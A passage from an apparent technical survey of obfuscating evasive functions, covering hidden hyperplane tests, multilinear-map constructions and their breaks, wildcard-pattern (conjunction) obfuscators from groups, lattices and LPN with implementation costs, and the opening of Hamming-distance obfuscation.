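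In this tiny group, anyone can look up the exponents in a table. In a 256-bit elliptic-curve group, where nobody knows how to compute them on an ordinary computer, each published value takes about 32 bytes and a test requires one exponentiation per coordinate.

In two dimensions the owner can scale the secret to (1, s), and the published values become (g, g^s), which is Canetti's pair from the previous section. The input (y, −1) lies on the hidden line exactly when y = s, so the password checker is the smallest case of the hyperplane test.

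The program reveals only whether the weighted sum is exactly zero, but a linear classifier must test whether the sum is positive. A classifier's weights are also often small integers, which an attacker can find by trial. The section on linear classifiers discusses both problems.

### Nothing but linear tests

An attacker can multiply the published values together in any combination. Each such product is g^⟨a, x⟩ for some x that the attacker knows, and checking whether it equals the identity amounts to running the program on x. For instance, if a₂ = 0, the code shows that the second published value is 1, but a query on (0, 1, 0) would reveal the same thing. The construction is secure if these linear tests are the most useful thing an attacker can do with the published values.

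DDH does not guarantee this. Suppose the secret is (1, s, s³) for a random s. Queries do not help reveal that the third coordinate is the cube of the second, because the program rejects almost every input. But someone who could distinguish g^(s³) from a random group element, given g and g^s, would learn it from the code. Canetti and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm for problems of this kind in groups where DDH holds, but DDH concerns products of two random exponents and does not seem to rule one out. Worst-case VBB has to hold for every secret vector, so the proof must rule out attacks that exploit this relation, any other non-linear relation, or coordinates with little entropy.

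Canetti and colleagues assume all of this in one inequality. Let L and R be any two distributions of vectors with d coordinates, and let n be the bit length of p. For every efficient attacker A there is a polynomial q such that

|Pr[A(g^(l₁), …, g^(l_d)) = 1] − Pr[A(g^(r₁), …, g^(r_d)) = 1]| ≤ q(n) · max over x of |Pr[⟨l, x⟩ = 0] − Pr[⟨r, x⟩ = 0]|

where l comes from L, r comes from R, and g is a random group element. The left side measures how well A distinguishes the two distributions when it sees the vectors only in the exponent. The maximum on the right measures how well the best single linear test distinguishes them. A may do better than that test, for instance by trying many tests, but only by a polynomial factor. If every linear test has a negligible advantage, so does every efficient attacker.

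Ordinary DDH is a special case of the assumption in dimension four. Let L consist of the vectors (1, a, b, ab) and R of the vectors (1, a, b, c), with a, b and c random. Any fixed non-zero linear test is zero with probability at most 2/p on either distribution, so the assumption implies that no attacker can tell L from R. In dimension two, Canetti and colleagues derive the inequality from the stronger DDH variant that Canetti had used for passwords. They have no such derivation for higher dimensions. Each dimension's assumption implies the one below it.

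The assumption also depends on the choice of group. It is false in elliptic-curve groups that have a symmetric pairing, an operation that multiplies two hidden exponents and gives the result in another group. An attacker can recognise the secret (1, s, s²) by pairing the second published value with itself and the first with the third, then checking whether the results match.

As evidence for the assumption, Canetti and colleagues give a generic-group proof that covers every fixed dimension. A generic attacker learns something only when two products it has computed are equal, and each such comparison is a linear test on the hidden vector. The proof does not cover the fastest known methods for discrete logarithms modulo a prime, which exploit the way the group represents its elements. It also does not cover Shor's algorithm, which would recover the ratios between the vector's coordinates on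 a quantum computer.

Refuting the assumption could take a lot of work. A critic has to find two distributions and an attacker that distinguishes them, and also show that no linear test can distinguish them, which may require a long computation.

### The simulator and its list of tests

Average-case security follows almost immediately. Take a distribution of secrets that is evasive apart from the zero vector, and a yes/no fact about the secret that is neither very rare nor almost certain. Let L be the secrets for which the fact is true and R the rest. Fixed linear tests almost never succeed on secrets from L or R, so they cannot separate the two sets. By the assumption, an attacker who sees the obfuscated code cannot separate them either.

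The worst-case proof is harder because some queries may succeed. It relies on a lemma that, for any attacker A and error bound, gives a list of polynomially many test vectors. If two secrets give the same accept/reject answers on the whole list, A behaves almost identically on their obfuscations. The simulator has the list built in and runs every test on its sealed box. It then solves the linear equations from the accepted tests, picks a random solution that the other tests reject, obfuscates it, and runs A on the result. A's output will be about the same as on the real obfuscation, even though the chosen vector may be quite different from the real secret.

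To prove the lemma, Canetti and colleagues suppose that no short list works for A. Then for any such list, there is a pair of secrets that agree on every test in it but that A can distinguish. They collect these pairs one at a time, extending the list after each with tests chosen so that a linear test that has already separated several pairs can't separate any more. A linear-algebra argument shows that any single test separates at most d of the collected pairs, so in three dimensions it separates at most three out of a thousand. A distinguishes all of them, and keeping only the pairs that straddle a common threshold turns A into an attacker that reliably tells the two sides apart, which contradicts the assumption.

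The list also limits the theorem to a constant number of dimensions. Each extension must account for every combination of up to d − 2 vectors collected so far, so N pairs lead to a list of roughly N^(d−1) tests. A thousand pairs give about a million tests in three dimensions and 10^27 in ten. The obfuscator itself runs well even in ten thousand dimensions. The average-case argument does not need the list, though one then has to assume the inequality for dimensions that grow with n.

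The built-in list has the same drawbacks here as in the proofs for point functions. Beullens and Wee (2022), in *Obfuscating Simple Functionalities from Knowledge assumptions*, remove the list for Canetti's password checker by assuming more about attackers. Because g is random, the exponents behind an obfuscated program are a random multiple of the secret vector. They assume that whenever an attacker can tell group elements with such exponents from random ones, an efficient algorithm can produce a non-zero vector orthogonal to the secret, which is an input the program accepts. The algorithm succeeds with a probability not much smaller than the attacker's advantage.

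The simulator runs this algorithm many times and tries each output on its sealed box. If the box accepts one, the ratio of its two coordinates reveals the password. If the box never accepts, the attacker's advantage was probably tiny, and the simulator can use random group elements instead. Beullens and Wee show that their assumption, too, holds in the generic group model. They also use it to prove that many obfuscated password checkers remain secure when published together. Their simulator is efficient, whereas the one in Bitansky and Canetti's earlier proof needed unlimited computing time.

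Canetti and colleagues could not prove from their assumption that even two obfuscated hyperplane programs are secure together. To release a message to anyone who supplies a non-zero point on the hyperplane, they combine many obfuscated programs, as in the digital locker of the previous section, so they have to assume that the whole collection is secure.

VBB also permits tampering. In the small example, someone who knows neither vector can change the secret from (3, 5, 4) to (5, 3, 4) by swapping the first two values. *Studies in program obfuscation* (Varia, 2010) proposes definitions that forbid such changes or require that users can detect them, and constructs obfuscators of both kinds for some classes of programs.

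### Points that are hard to find, and a signature scheme

The theorem that average-case VBB implies input-hiding does not apply to planes in three dimensions, because each plane contains p² points, which is far too many. For uniformly random secrets, a direct argument proves input-hiding, assuming only that discrete logarithms are hard.

Suppose an attacker can find non-zero accepted inputs. Then someone can use the attacker to find the exponent s in h = g^s. She chooses all but one of the secret coordinates herself, puts h in the remaining position, and gives the resulting program to the attacker. The accepted input gives her a linear equation in which s is the only unknown. In the small example, she chooses the exponents 3 and 5 but does not know the logarithm of 16. The attacker returns the point (1, 1, 9), so she solves 3 + 5 + 9s = 0 modulo 11 and finds s = 4. If the input has a zero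 in the position of h, the equation does not determine s. In any dimension d, however, choosing the position at random avoids this at least once in d attempts on average.

Canetti and colleagues build digital signatures from the difficulty of finding points on a hidden plane. The signer picks a secret vector (a₁, a₂, 1) and publishes the obfuscated test for its plane and a random number c. To sign a message m, the signer computes the number σ for which (cm, σ, 1) lies on the plane. Anyone can check the signature by running the obfuscated test on that point. To forge a signature, an attacker has to find a point on the plane that belongs to a different message.

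Each key can sign only one message, because two signatures give two linear equations for the two unknowns a₁ and a₂. In return, signatures remain unforgeable even if the attacker learns the output of any function of the 2n-bit secret key, as long as that output is shorter than n bits by slightly more than log n. This bound is nearly optimal, because an n-bit leak could reveal σ for a message of the attacker's choice, which is a forgery. The basic scheme protects only against attackers who choose the message they want signed before they see the public key, but a standard conversion removes that restriction. Canetti and colleagues offer the scheme mainly as an illustration and acknowledge that earlier work reached the same leakage bound under much weaker assumptions.

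### Curved surfaces and multilinear maps

The hyperplane program can already test some non-linear equations. A user with two numbers x and y can compute the product xy and enter the vector (x, y, xy). The published values 8, 9 and 16 then test whether 3x + 5y + 4xy = 0 modulo 11. The point x = 1, y = 7 satisfies this equation, because 3 + 35 + 28 = 66. Only the coefficients need to be secret, so the user can multiply her own inputs in the clear. If the coefficients are random, the average-case argument applies unchanged.

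This trick requires a published value for every term of the equation. For example, a program might check whether (x₁ + k₁)(x₂ + k₂)⋯(x₄₀ + k₄₀) equals k₀, where all the k's are secret. Multiplied out, the product has 2^40 terms, more than a trillion. Evaluating it without expanding it would require multiplying hidden numbers together, which nobody can do if the hyperplane assumption holds.

Barak, Bitansky and colleagues therefore used multilinear maps, also called graded encodings. Each encoding hides a number and has a level. Anyone can encode a number at level 1, add encodings at the same level, and multiply encodings, which adds their levels. Anyone can also test whether an encoding at a fixed top level contains 0. With a top level of D, users can evaluate polynomials of degree up to D on hidden numbers, whereas an ordinary group allows only degree 1.

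The class being obfuscated consists of programs that accept x when U(k, x) = 0, where U is a public polynomial of limited degree and k is a secret vector modulo a large prime p. In the hyperplane test, U is the inner product. By the Schwartz-Zippel lemma, a non-zero polynomial of degree D vanishes on at most a fraction D/p of all points, so a fixed input x is accepted either for every k or for hardly any. The class is evasive except on the inputs accepted for every k, such as the zero vector in the hyperplane test, which anyone can recognise without knowing k.

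The simpler of their two constructions publishes an encoding of each secret number. The user encodes the input, evaluates U on the encodings, and applies the zero test. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues prove that this is input-hiding if nobody can recover a random number from its encoding. Their proof generalises the discrete-logarithm argument for planes. They place the encoding of an unknown number among the secrets, and any accepted input the attacker finds then gives a polynomial equation in that unknown. The equation has at most D solutions, so guessing one of them recovers the number often enough to contradict the assumption. If the unknown drops out of the equation, they use the polynomial's coefficients to derive another equation that still contains it.

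To get average-case VBB, they publish two encodings for each secret number k, one of a random r and one of the product rk. This is the multilinear counterpart of Canetti's pair, and their new assumption is that the two encodings reveal no yes/no fact about k. The user treats each pair as a fraction with numerator rk and denominator r. Adding two fractions involves multiplying each numerator by the other's denominator, so additions use up levels just as multiplications do. The required top level doubles with every layer of the computation, so the construction handles only formulas of at most logarithmic depth.

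### The maps fail

These theorems need a multilinear map that satisfies the assumptions. Two candidates existed when Barak, Bitansky and colleagues wrote. They noted that both assumptions fail for the map of Garg, Gentry and Halevi if everyone can encode numbers of their choice, which the constructions require. They knew of no attack on the map of Coron, Lepoint and Tibouchi, but Cheon and colleagues presented one in 2015 that broke it. *Post-Zeroizing Obfuscation* (Badrinarayanan, Miles and colleagues, 2015) described the assumptions behind the earlier obfuscators as "now known to be false".

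The attacks exploit the zero test. In the definition, the test returns only yes or no, but in the candidate maps a successful test also produces a number that depends on the map's secret parameters. An attacker with many suitable encodings of zero can use these numbers to break the map. In the constructions for polynomials, anyone can produce many encodings of zero.

Badrinarayanan and colleagues responded with an obfuscator for all evasive functions that gives an attacker only a negligible probability of creating even one encoding of zero at the top level. Evasive functions suit this approach because running the program produces a zero only on an accepted input, which the attacker cannot find. The proof covers attackers who add, multiply and test encodings in the permitted ways. It accounts for all the attacks known at the time because it treats a single top-level zero as a complete break,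 but it still relies on an idealised model of the map.

Obfuscation from multilinear maps was also too slow and produced programs too large to be practical. Badrinarayanan and colleagues cite an implementation by Apon and colleagues that obfuscated a check for a 16-bit password, which has only 65,536 possible values. The obfuscated program filled 31 gigabytes, took more than six hours to generate, and needed about eleven minutes to check one input.

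Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) no longer depends on such maps, but it solves only part of the problem. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues point out that an iO obfuscation of a program hides whatever any other obfuscation of comparable size would hide. If an input-hiding obfuscator for polynomial tests exists, iO provides one, but someone still has to prove that such an obfuscator exists.

iO gives a concrete guarantee for linear equations, called subspace-hiding obfuscation, which Mark Zhandry introduced. As *Hidden Cosets and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2021) explains, the obfuscated program tests membership in a secret subspace S, the set of solutions to several linear equations. Someone who holds the program cannot tell whether it accepts only S or a random larger subspace that contains S. This follows from iO and injective one-way functions, provided that the larger subspace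 is still a negligible part of the whole space. The coordinates may even be single bits, if enough independent equations still define the larger subspace.

Subspace-hiding is narrower than VBB because it hides only one particular difference, not every yes/no fact. Zhandry used it to build quantum money that anyone can verify. Cryptographers still use it in protocols for quantum computers, as in *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025).

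### Systems of equations, without multilinear maps

Galbraith and Li (2022), in *Obfuscation of Evasive Algebraic Set Membership*, returned to the polynomial case with more conventional assumptions. They hide algebraic sets, which are the sets of common solutions to systems of polynomial equations, and drop the requirement that the field be exponentially large. The work appeared in a journal in 2025.

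Over a small field, a program needs to test several equations to be evasive. A random equation between bits holds for about half of all inputs, but 128 independent ones all hold with probability 2^−128. The program has to test them together and output only whether all of them hold. If it output each result separately, an attacker could reconstruct a linear equation in n bits from n + 1 queries, by trying the all-zero input and then switching on one bit at a time.

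Galbraith and Li give one obfuscator for affine algebraic sets, the ordinary solution sets of polynomial equations. It works over any finite field and relies on the preimage resistance of hash functions, meaning that nobody can find an input with a given hash value. A different obfuscator, which requires a field of at most polynomial size, also covers projective sets. In these sets, a vector and its non-zero multiples count as the same point, as they do on a hyperplane through the origin.

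The obfuscator's security rests on the assumptions needed to obfuscate a simpler kind of test, the small-superset test. This test has a secret set X and accepts a set Y if Y contains all of X and is not too large. *Small Superset and Big Subset Obfuscation* (2020) bases the security of obfuscating such tests on the subset product problem, which is to find which primes were secretly chosen from a known list, given their product modulo some number. According to the dissertation *Algebraic Membership Obfuscation*, anyone who could solve this problem efficiently could also compute discrete logarithms.

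Galbraith and Li prove that both of their obfuscators are input-hiding. They do not prove VBB, which is neither a stronger nor a weaker guarantee. Input-hiding means that nobody can find a solution of the hidden system, but the code might still reveal how many equations there are, some of their coefficients, or whether two programs hide the same system. Input-hiding is enough for the software patches described earlier. A company that considers the equations themselves a trade secret would need VBB, which Canetti and colleagues prove for hyperplanes.

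## Matching a hidden pattern with wildcards: conjunctions

A conjunction checks some bits of its input against fixed values and ignores the rest. For the 8-bit pattern 1★0★★01★, where each star is a wildcard, the program accepts any input whose first bit is 1, third bit is 0, sixth bit is 0 and seventh bit is 1. For example, it accepts 10000010 and 11011011 but rejects 00000010 because the first bit is wrong. With no wildcards, the program would be a password checker. An obfuscator for conjunctions has to hide which positions matter as well as the values they must have.

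No obfuscator can hide this pattern. It accepts 16 of the 256 possible inputs, so an attacker who tries random inputs finds a match after about 16 attempts. The attacker then uses eight more queries to flip each bit of the match in turn. If the program still accepts, that position is a wildcard, and otherwise it is fixed to the match's original bit. In general, a random input matches a pattern with n positions and w wildcards with probability 2^−(n−w), so the number of fixed positions must grow faster than log n for the class to be evasive.

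The fixed values also have to be unpredictable. Suppose every fixed bit is 1 and only the positions are secret. There are 2^n such patterns, yet the all-ones input matches every one. *Obfuscating Conjunctions* (Brakerski and Rothblum, 2013) therefore requires the fixed values to have enough min-entropy even for someone who knows where the wildcards are. This condition applies to how the owner chooses patterns. The attacker is not given the wildcard positions, and the paper's theorem proves that the obfuscation hides them too.

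Suppose an organisation has k passwords, each for a different resource, and a gatekeeper wants to check whether a visitor knows the passwords for some combination of resources without revealing which combination. A conjunction can take all k passwords as input and ignore the irrelevant ones. However, a visitor who passes the check can discover the combination by changing one password at a time and seeing whether the check still passes. Virtual black-box (VBB) security permits this, because black-box access to the conjunction would reveal the same thing.

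The same problem affects some uses in machine learning. *Implementing Conjunction Obfuscation under Entropic Ring LWE*, by Cousins, Di Crescenzo and colleagues, used obfuscated conjunctions to recognise handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of images. Anyone with an image that the program accepts can recover the pattern by flipping bits of the program's input, so the obfuscation protects such a classifier only from people who cannot produce an accepted image.

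### From multilinear maps to lattices

Brakerski and Rothblum built their obfuscator from multilinear maps, the encodings described in the previous section that let anyone multiply hidden numbers. The obfuscator picks a random number α for each position and bit value, except that at a wildcard the two bit values share the same α. Each input has a product, obtained by multiplying the α's for its bits, and all matching inputs have the same product P. To hide where the two bit values share an α, the obfuscator draws a fresh random ρ for each position and bit value and publishes encodings of ρ and ρα, as in Canetti's pair. It disguises P the same way. The user compares the input's product with P by cross-multiplying, as one would compare two fractions.

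The security proof first deals with P, which connects all the positions. Given the α's, P is a hash of the fixed values that keeps nearly all of their entropy. Under an assumption similar to Canetti's, the encoding of P therefore looks like the encoding of an unrelated random number. Once that number replaces P, the positions are no longer connected, and a DDH-type assumption at each position hides whether the two α's are equal. Brakerski and Rothblum also proved security for every conjunction, whatever its distribution, against attackers who treat the encodings as black boxes. They conjectured that the same holds against all efficient attackers. The attacks on multilinear maps left no sound map to which either the theorem or the conjecture could apply.

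In 2016 Brakerski, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, in *Obfuscating Conjunctions under Entropic Ring LWE*, kept the pairs and the product P but replaced the maps. They use a chain of public vectors A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, whose entries are polynomials. To encode a small secret polynomial s between A₀ and A₁, the owner finds a matrix R with small entries such that

A₀R = sA₁ + e,

where e is a small random error. Finding R requires secret information about A₀ that only the owner has. If R₁ encodes s₁ between A₀ and A₁, and R₂ encodes s₂ between A₁ and A₂, then

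A₀R₁R₂ = (s₁A₁ + e₁)R₂ = s₁s₂A₂ + s₁e₂ + e₁R₂.

The last two terms are still fairly small, so R₁R₂ encodes s₁s₂ between A₀ and A₂. The user compares two encoded products by checking whether A₀ times their difference is small. The attacks on the earlier maps needed many encodings of zero, which this scheme does not provide.

The proof relies on an "entropic" version of Ring-LWE. The secret in ordinary Ring-LWE is a random polynomial, but here it is a product of public polynomials selected by secret bits. For plain LWE, earlier work had shown that secrets with enough entropy are about as safe as shorter random ones. Brakerski and colleagues knew of no such result for rings, and their secrets had too little entropy for the LWE result anyway. Ring-LWE also involves lattices with additional algebraic structure, and this report discusses attacks on such lattices later. In 2017 Wichs and Zirdelis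 showed how to obfuscate conjunctions based on ordinary LWE, as a special case of their work on compute-and-compare programs.

### A polynomial in the exponent

Bishop, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Obfuscation Scheme for Pattern-Matching with Wildcards*, needed only an ordinary group of prime order p, with a generator g. Their obfuscator starts with a random polynomial that is zero at zero:

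F(z) = a₁z + a₂z² + … + a₍ₙ₋₁₎zⁿ⁻¹ (mod p)

The scheme assigns the number 2i + b to bit value b at position i and publishes a table of 2n group elements. The entry for 2i + b is g raised to the power F(2i + b), where F is a polynomial, if the pattern allows b at position i, and a random group element otherwise. A wildcard allows both bit values, so both of its entries are computed from F.

A user with an n-bit input picks the entry for each of its bits. Any n values of F determine F(0), because F has degree at most n − 1. If z₁, …, zₙ are the numbers assigned to the chosen entries, then

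F(0) = C₁F(z₁) + … + CₙF(zₙ), where Cᵢ is the product of zⱼ/(zⱼ − zᵢ) over all j ≠ i.

The user can compute these multipliers without knowing F. She raises each chosen entry to its multiplier and multiplies the results. If the input matches, the product is g^F(0) = g^0 = 1. If the input has a forbidden bit, the product includes a random element and equals 1 with probability only 1/p.

For a three-bit example, take the pattern 1★0 and the group of powers of 2 modulo 23, which has 11 elements. Let F(z) = z² − 2z modulo 11. The pattern allows the bit values with numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6, where F equals 3, 8, 4 and 2. The corresponding powers of 2 are 8, 3, 16 and 4. The obfuscator fills the two forbidden places with random elements, say 18 and 9, and publishes this table:

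| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 18 | 3 | 4 |
| Bit 1 | 8 | 16 | 9 |

On input 110, the user picks 8, 16 and 4, whose numbers are 3, 5 and 6. The multipliers are 5, 2 and 5 modulo 11. The product 8⁵ · 16² · 4⁵ is 1 modulo 23, so the program accepts. On input 101, the user picks 8, 3 and 9, and the multipliers are 7, 4 and 1. The product is 8 modulo 23, so the program rejects.

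The table puts the values of F in exponents to prevent a well-known kind of attack. If it listed them directly, a pattern with many wildcards would produce many correct values and few random ones, and decoding algorithms for Reed-Solomon codes could then find F and expose the random entries. Those algorithms have to multiply table values, but honest users only need to add them with known multipliers. A group in which discrete logarithms are hard allows the additions and seems to prevent the multiplications. A quantum computer could recover the values from the exponents and then run the decoder.

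The proof is in the generic group model, where an attacker learns something only by finding a combination of entries that collapses to 1. Such a combination needs at least n correct entries and no random ones. Bishop and colleagues show that an attacker is unlikely to find one when the owner draws the pattern uniformly from those with a given number of wildcards, up to three quarters of the positions.

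The bound is weak for short patterns. When three quarters of the positions are wildcards, each of the attacker's comparisons succeeds with probability at most about 2^(−0.0613n), and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of group operations. For an attacker with 2^40 operations, the bound falls to 2^−40 only at about 2,000 positions. The bound is weak because the counting argument is loose, not because an attack is known. In 2019 Bartusek, Lepoint, Ma and Zhandry gave a sharper argument that covers uniformly drawn patterns as long as the number of fixed positions grows faster than log n.

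### Testing half a pattern at once

Honest users take one entry from each position, but an attacker can choose entries differently. Beullens and Wee take both entries from each of the first n/2 positions, which also gives n entries. If all those positions are wildcards, the combination equals 1. Someone who has the code can therefore test whether any chosen half of the pattern consists of wildcards. Someone who has only a sealed box cannot feasibly do this when the remaining positions hold, say, 64 random bits, because the box rejects every query that anyone has time to make. The construction therefore does not satisfy VBB for every pattern.

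This could matter in practice because real patterns are rarely uniform. A filter for dangerous requests might fix some bytes at the start and ignore everything after them. An attacker who suspects such a layout could confirm it from the code.

Beullens and Wee show that the table hides exactly a "big subset" test, which accepts any selection of at least n entries that are all valid, meaning that they lie on the polynomial. They prove full VBB for big-subset tests with the same knowledge assumption and the same kind of simulator as for Canetti's password checker. Here, the algorithm that the assumption provides finds a combination of entries that evaluates to 1, and those entries form an accepted selection. Starting from that selection, the simulator can use queries to identify all the valid entries, then build a genuine obfuscation and run the attacker on it.

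A simulator that can query only the pattern may need 2^(n/2) queries to answer one big-subset query. Beullens and Wee therefore prove VBB security for patterns with a simulator that takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. Their attack shows that 2^(0.499n) steps are not enough.

For average-case security, they find a threshold at about n bits of min-entropy. Any fixed selection of n entries is valid for at most 2^n patterns. If the pattern has n + k bits of min-entropy, each of those patterns occurs with probability at most 2^−(n+k), so the selection is valid with probability at most 2^−k. Average-case security therefore holds for any distribution where k grows faster than log n. A uniformly random string of zeros, ones and stars has about 1.58n bits of min-entropy, and the distributions that Bishop and colleagues covered have at least 1.06n bits for large n.

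Below the threshold, security can fail. Suppose the first a positions hold random bits, the next a are wildcards, and each remaining position is either 0 or a wildcard with equal probability. This distribution has n − a bits of min-entropy, and it is evasive if a grows faster than log n. But an attacker can select both entries for each of the a wildcards and the zero entry for each of the last n − 2a positions. All n entries are valid, so combining them always gives 1, which almost never happens for a uniformly random pattern.

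The attack also works against a wide family of schemes that publish linear functions of secrets in the exponent. Beullens and Wee leave open whether an efficient group-based scheme can protect every distribution with δn bits of min-entropy, for any constant δ > 0.

### A sum of random columns

Bartusek, Lepoint, Ma and Zhandry also found a way to do without the group. They start by treating the table of Bishop and colleagues as a codeword with errors. The values of F at all 2n points form the codeword, and the random entries are the errors. Every codeword satisfies a known set of linear equations. If the obfuscator evaluates the left-hand sides of these equations on the table, the polynomial cancels and leaves a shorter list, called the syndrome, that depends only on the errors. Publishing the syndrome in the exponent takes n + 1 group elements instead of 2n, a saving that Beullens and Wee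 found independently.

This "dual" scheme also works with a random binary code. The obfuscator generates a public table of random bits with 2n columns, one for each combination of position and bit value. Each column has n + t bits, where t might be 128. The obfuscator adds the columns for the forbidden bit values, modulo 2, and publishes the sum v. For the pattern 1★0, v is the column for "position 1 is 0" plus the column for "position 3 is 1".

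To test an input, the user collects the n columns for the bit values that the input does not have and uses Gaussian elimination to check whether v is a sum of some of them. For input 110, the user collects the columns for "position 1 is 0", "position 2 is 0" and "position 3 is 1". They include both parts of v, so the program accepts. For input 010, the column for "position 1 is 0" is missing. The collected columns can still produce v by accident, but only with probability about 2^−t. With 1,024 positions and t = 128, the public table takes up 295 kilobytes and v 144 bytes.

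To find the pattern, an attacker has to work out which columns the obfuscator added. This would be the syndrome form of LPN if the obfuscator had chosen the columns independently at random, but the choice has structure because a pattern never forbids both values at the same position. Viewed as noisy equations, the program gives the attacker n pairs of equations, and at least one equation in each pair has no noise. The product of the two errors in a pair is therefore always zero, which gives a quadratic equation in the secret. Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge showed how to solve such systems by treating every product of two unknowns as a new unknown. Their method needs roughly n²/2 pairs when the secret has n bits, but the program contains only n.

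A reduction from standard LPN has to create this structure without knowing where the noise is. It can start from n noisy equations in a short d-bit secret and proceed as follows.

1. Add many new secret bits and choose their values. The secret is now almost n bits long, and the reduction knows all but d of them.
2. Extend each noisy equation with random terms in the new bits, and adjust its right-hand side to match.
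3. Pair each noisy equation with a noise-free equation that involves only the new bits, and put the two in random order.
4. Apply a random invertible change of variables to all the equations, so that the old and new secret bits are no longer distinguishable.

The result has the form of an obfuscated pattern in which the noise determines the fixed positions, except that the noise-free equations together depend on d fewer variables than they should. This difference is statistically undetectable if d is much smaller than the square root of n, because there are 2^n ways to pick one equation from each pair, and random equations then also contain selections with this property. Anyone who can distinguish the obfuscated program from random bits can therefore distinguish noisy equations from random ones, which contradicts the LPN assumption.

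The argument covers patterns whose fixed values are random and whose wildcards make up a constant fraction of the positions, strictly between 0 and 1. It is asymptotic and proves little for practical lengths. With 1,000 positions, the original secret would have to be shorter than about 30 bits, so anyone could find it by trying every possibility.

*Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) applies this obfuscator to programs that a user can run on only one input. According to the paper, the obfuscator is secure against ordinary auxiliary input under LPN. The paper conjectures that it is also secure when the auxiliary input is a quantum state, provided that the accepted input keeps high entropy given that state.

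### Hiding few wildcards from unlimited attackers

For patterns with few wildcards, Bartusek and colleagues also constructed an obfuscator whose secrecy needs no hardness assumption. When there are no wildcards, for example, the obfuscator publishes 2n numbers modulo p, one for each position and bit value. They are random except that the n numbers for the secret string's bits add up to zero. The program accepts an input if the numbers for its bits add up to zero.

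With n = 256 and p close to 2^128, a random table would also contain about 2^128 strings whose numbers add up to zero. The distribution of the real table therefore differs from that of a random table by a statistical distance of at most about 2^−65. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power who lists all the accepted strings cannot tell which one the owner chose.

The drawback is that the program can give wrong answers. It accepts any particular wrong string with probability only 2^−128, but it still accepts a vast number of wrong strings, and a clever user might find one. Bartusek and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to random patterns with up to n^δ wildcards, for any constant δ below 1. If δ is below one half and discrete logarithms are hard to compute, they can also ensure that no efficient user finds an input that the program answers incorrectly.

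The table compares the average-case theorems. "Uniform" means that the owner draws the pattern uniformly from those with w wildcards.

| Obfuscator | Basis of the proof | Patterns covered |
|---|---|---|
| Brakerski and Rothblum | multilinear maps | fixed values with more than order log n bits of entropy, given the wildcard positions |
| Brakerski and colleagues | entropic Ring-LWE | fixed values with enough entropy, given the wildcard positions and auxiliary input |
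| Bishop and colleagues | generic group model | uniform, w up to 0.75n |
| Bartusek and colleagues, group version | generic group model | uniform, n − w growing faster than log n |
| Beullens and Wee | knowledge assumption | the same, and any distribution whose min-entropy exceeds n by more than order log n |
| Bartusek and colleagues, binary version | LPN | uniform, w a constant fraction of n |
| Bartusek and colleagues, few wildcards | no assumption | uniform, w up to n^δ with δ below 1 |

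The two earliest theorems cover patterns that are much less regular than those covered by most of the later ones. The entropic Ring-LWE theorem covers patterns whose wildcards follow a recognisable layout but whose fixed values are random, which the more efficient group constructions may not cover. Zobernig added a conjunction obfuscator based on the subset product problem.

### What a 64-bit pattern cost in 2018

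Cousins and colleagues implemented the entropic Ring-LWE construction in 2017 and presented it the following year. Obfuscating a 64-bit pattern took 6.7 hours on a server with 64 processor cores and two terabytes of memory. The obfuscated program filled 748 gigabytes and took about 2.5 seconds to check an input. An earlier program for a more general kind of obfuscation had taken 949 seconds to check a 64-bit input. For a 32-bit pattern, a four-core desktop computer produced a program of just under six gigabytes in seven minutes and ran it in 43 milliseconds.

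The program's size comes from its matrices. Every multiplication increases the errors, so the modulus must be large enough that the errors can still be told apart from real differences. Its length in bits grows in proportion to the number of multiplications. A larger modulus makes Ring-LWE easier to break unless the polynomials also become longer. In the 64-bit program, each polynomial has 8,192 coefficients of 360 bits. The program contains 4,098 encodings, each of which is a 22-by-22 matrix of these polynomials and takes up 178 megabytes.

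The program would need fewer encodings if it handled one bit at a time, but it would then need 65 levels of multiplication and much larger matrices. Cousins and colleagues estimated the total size of that version at 22,200 terabytes. Handling eight bits at a time reduced the levels to nine and the estimate to 77 terabytes, even though each level needs encodings for 256 possible bytes. A more compact way of generating the matrices brought the size below one terabyte.

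For the same 64-bit pattern, the table of Bishop and colleagues contains 128 group elements of 32 bytes each. It takes four kilobytes, about 180 million times less than the lattice program. The version with n + 1 elements takes about two kilobytes. Checking an input requires 64 exponentiations, which an ordinary computer can do in milliseconds.

Faster checks also help an attacker who guesses. Cousins and colleagues rate their 32-bit program at 53 bits of security, meaning that an attack takes 2^53 processor cycles, or about 39 days on one core. The pattern has eight wildcards, so only 24 bits are fixed, and an attacker expects to find a match after about 17 million random inputs. The other 29 bits come from the program's slowness. If a group-based program checked an input in five milliseconds, the same number of guesses would take about a day on one core.

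## Matching a hidden string with errors: Hamming distance

Two scans of the same finger never produce exactly the same data, so a program that tests for equality with a stored scan would reject its owner. A more forgiving program holds a secret n-bit string x and accepts an input y if the two differ in at most r places. The number of places where two strings differ is their Hamming distance, and the accepted strings form a Hamming ball of radius r around x. With r = 0, the program is a password checker. (The test also amounts to comparing a weighted sum with a threshold, so it is a special case of the linear classifiers discussed further on.)

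### How much the tolerance costs

A ball of radius r contains

B = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, r)

strings, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k places out of n. For n = 256 and r = 32, B is about 2^136. If x is uniformly random, the program accepts a fixed input with probability 2^136/2^256 = 2^−120, which is small enough for the class to count as evasive. Tolerating 32 errors has cost 136 of the 256 bits.

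For 256-bit strings and a radius of 32, Durbet, Thiry-Atighehchi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploit the Leak* that an attacker can spread guesses out so that each failure rules out every string within distance 32 of it. This takes roughly 2^120 guesses, whereas leaving 32 positions alone and trying every value of the other 224 takes up to 2^224. Guessing soon becomes easy as the radius grows. Two random 256-bit strings differ in 128 places on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so at r = 100 about one random guess in 3,500 succeeds.

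Uniformly random secrets are the easy case because they are spread evenly over all the possible strings. Real data form clusters, and ordinary min-entropy doesn't measure that. Suppose x is a random string within 32 places of some publicly known template. It has about 136 bits of min-entropy, yet the program always accepts the template. The right measure is the Hamming-ball min-entropy,

−log₂ (max over y of Pr[x is within distance r of y]),

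which is zero in this example.

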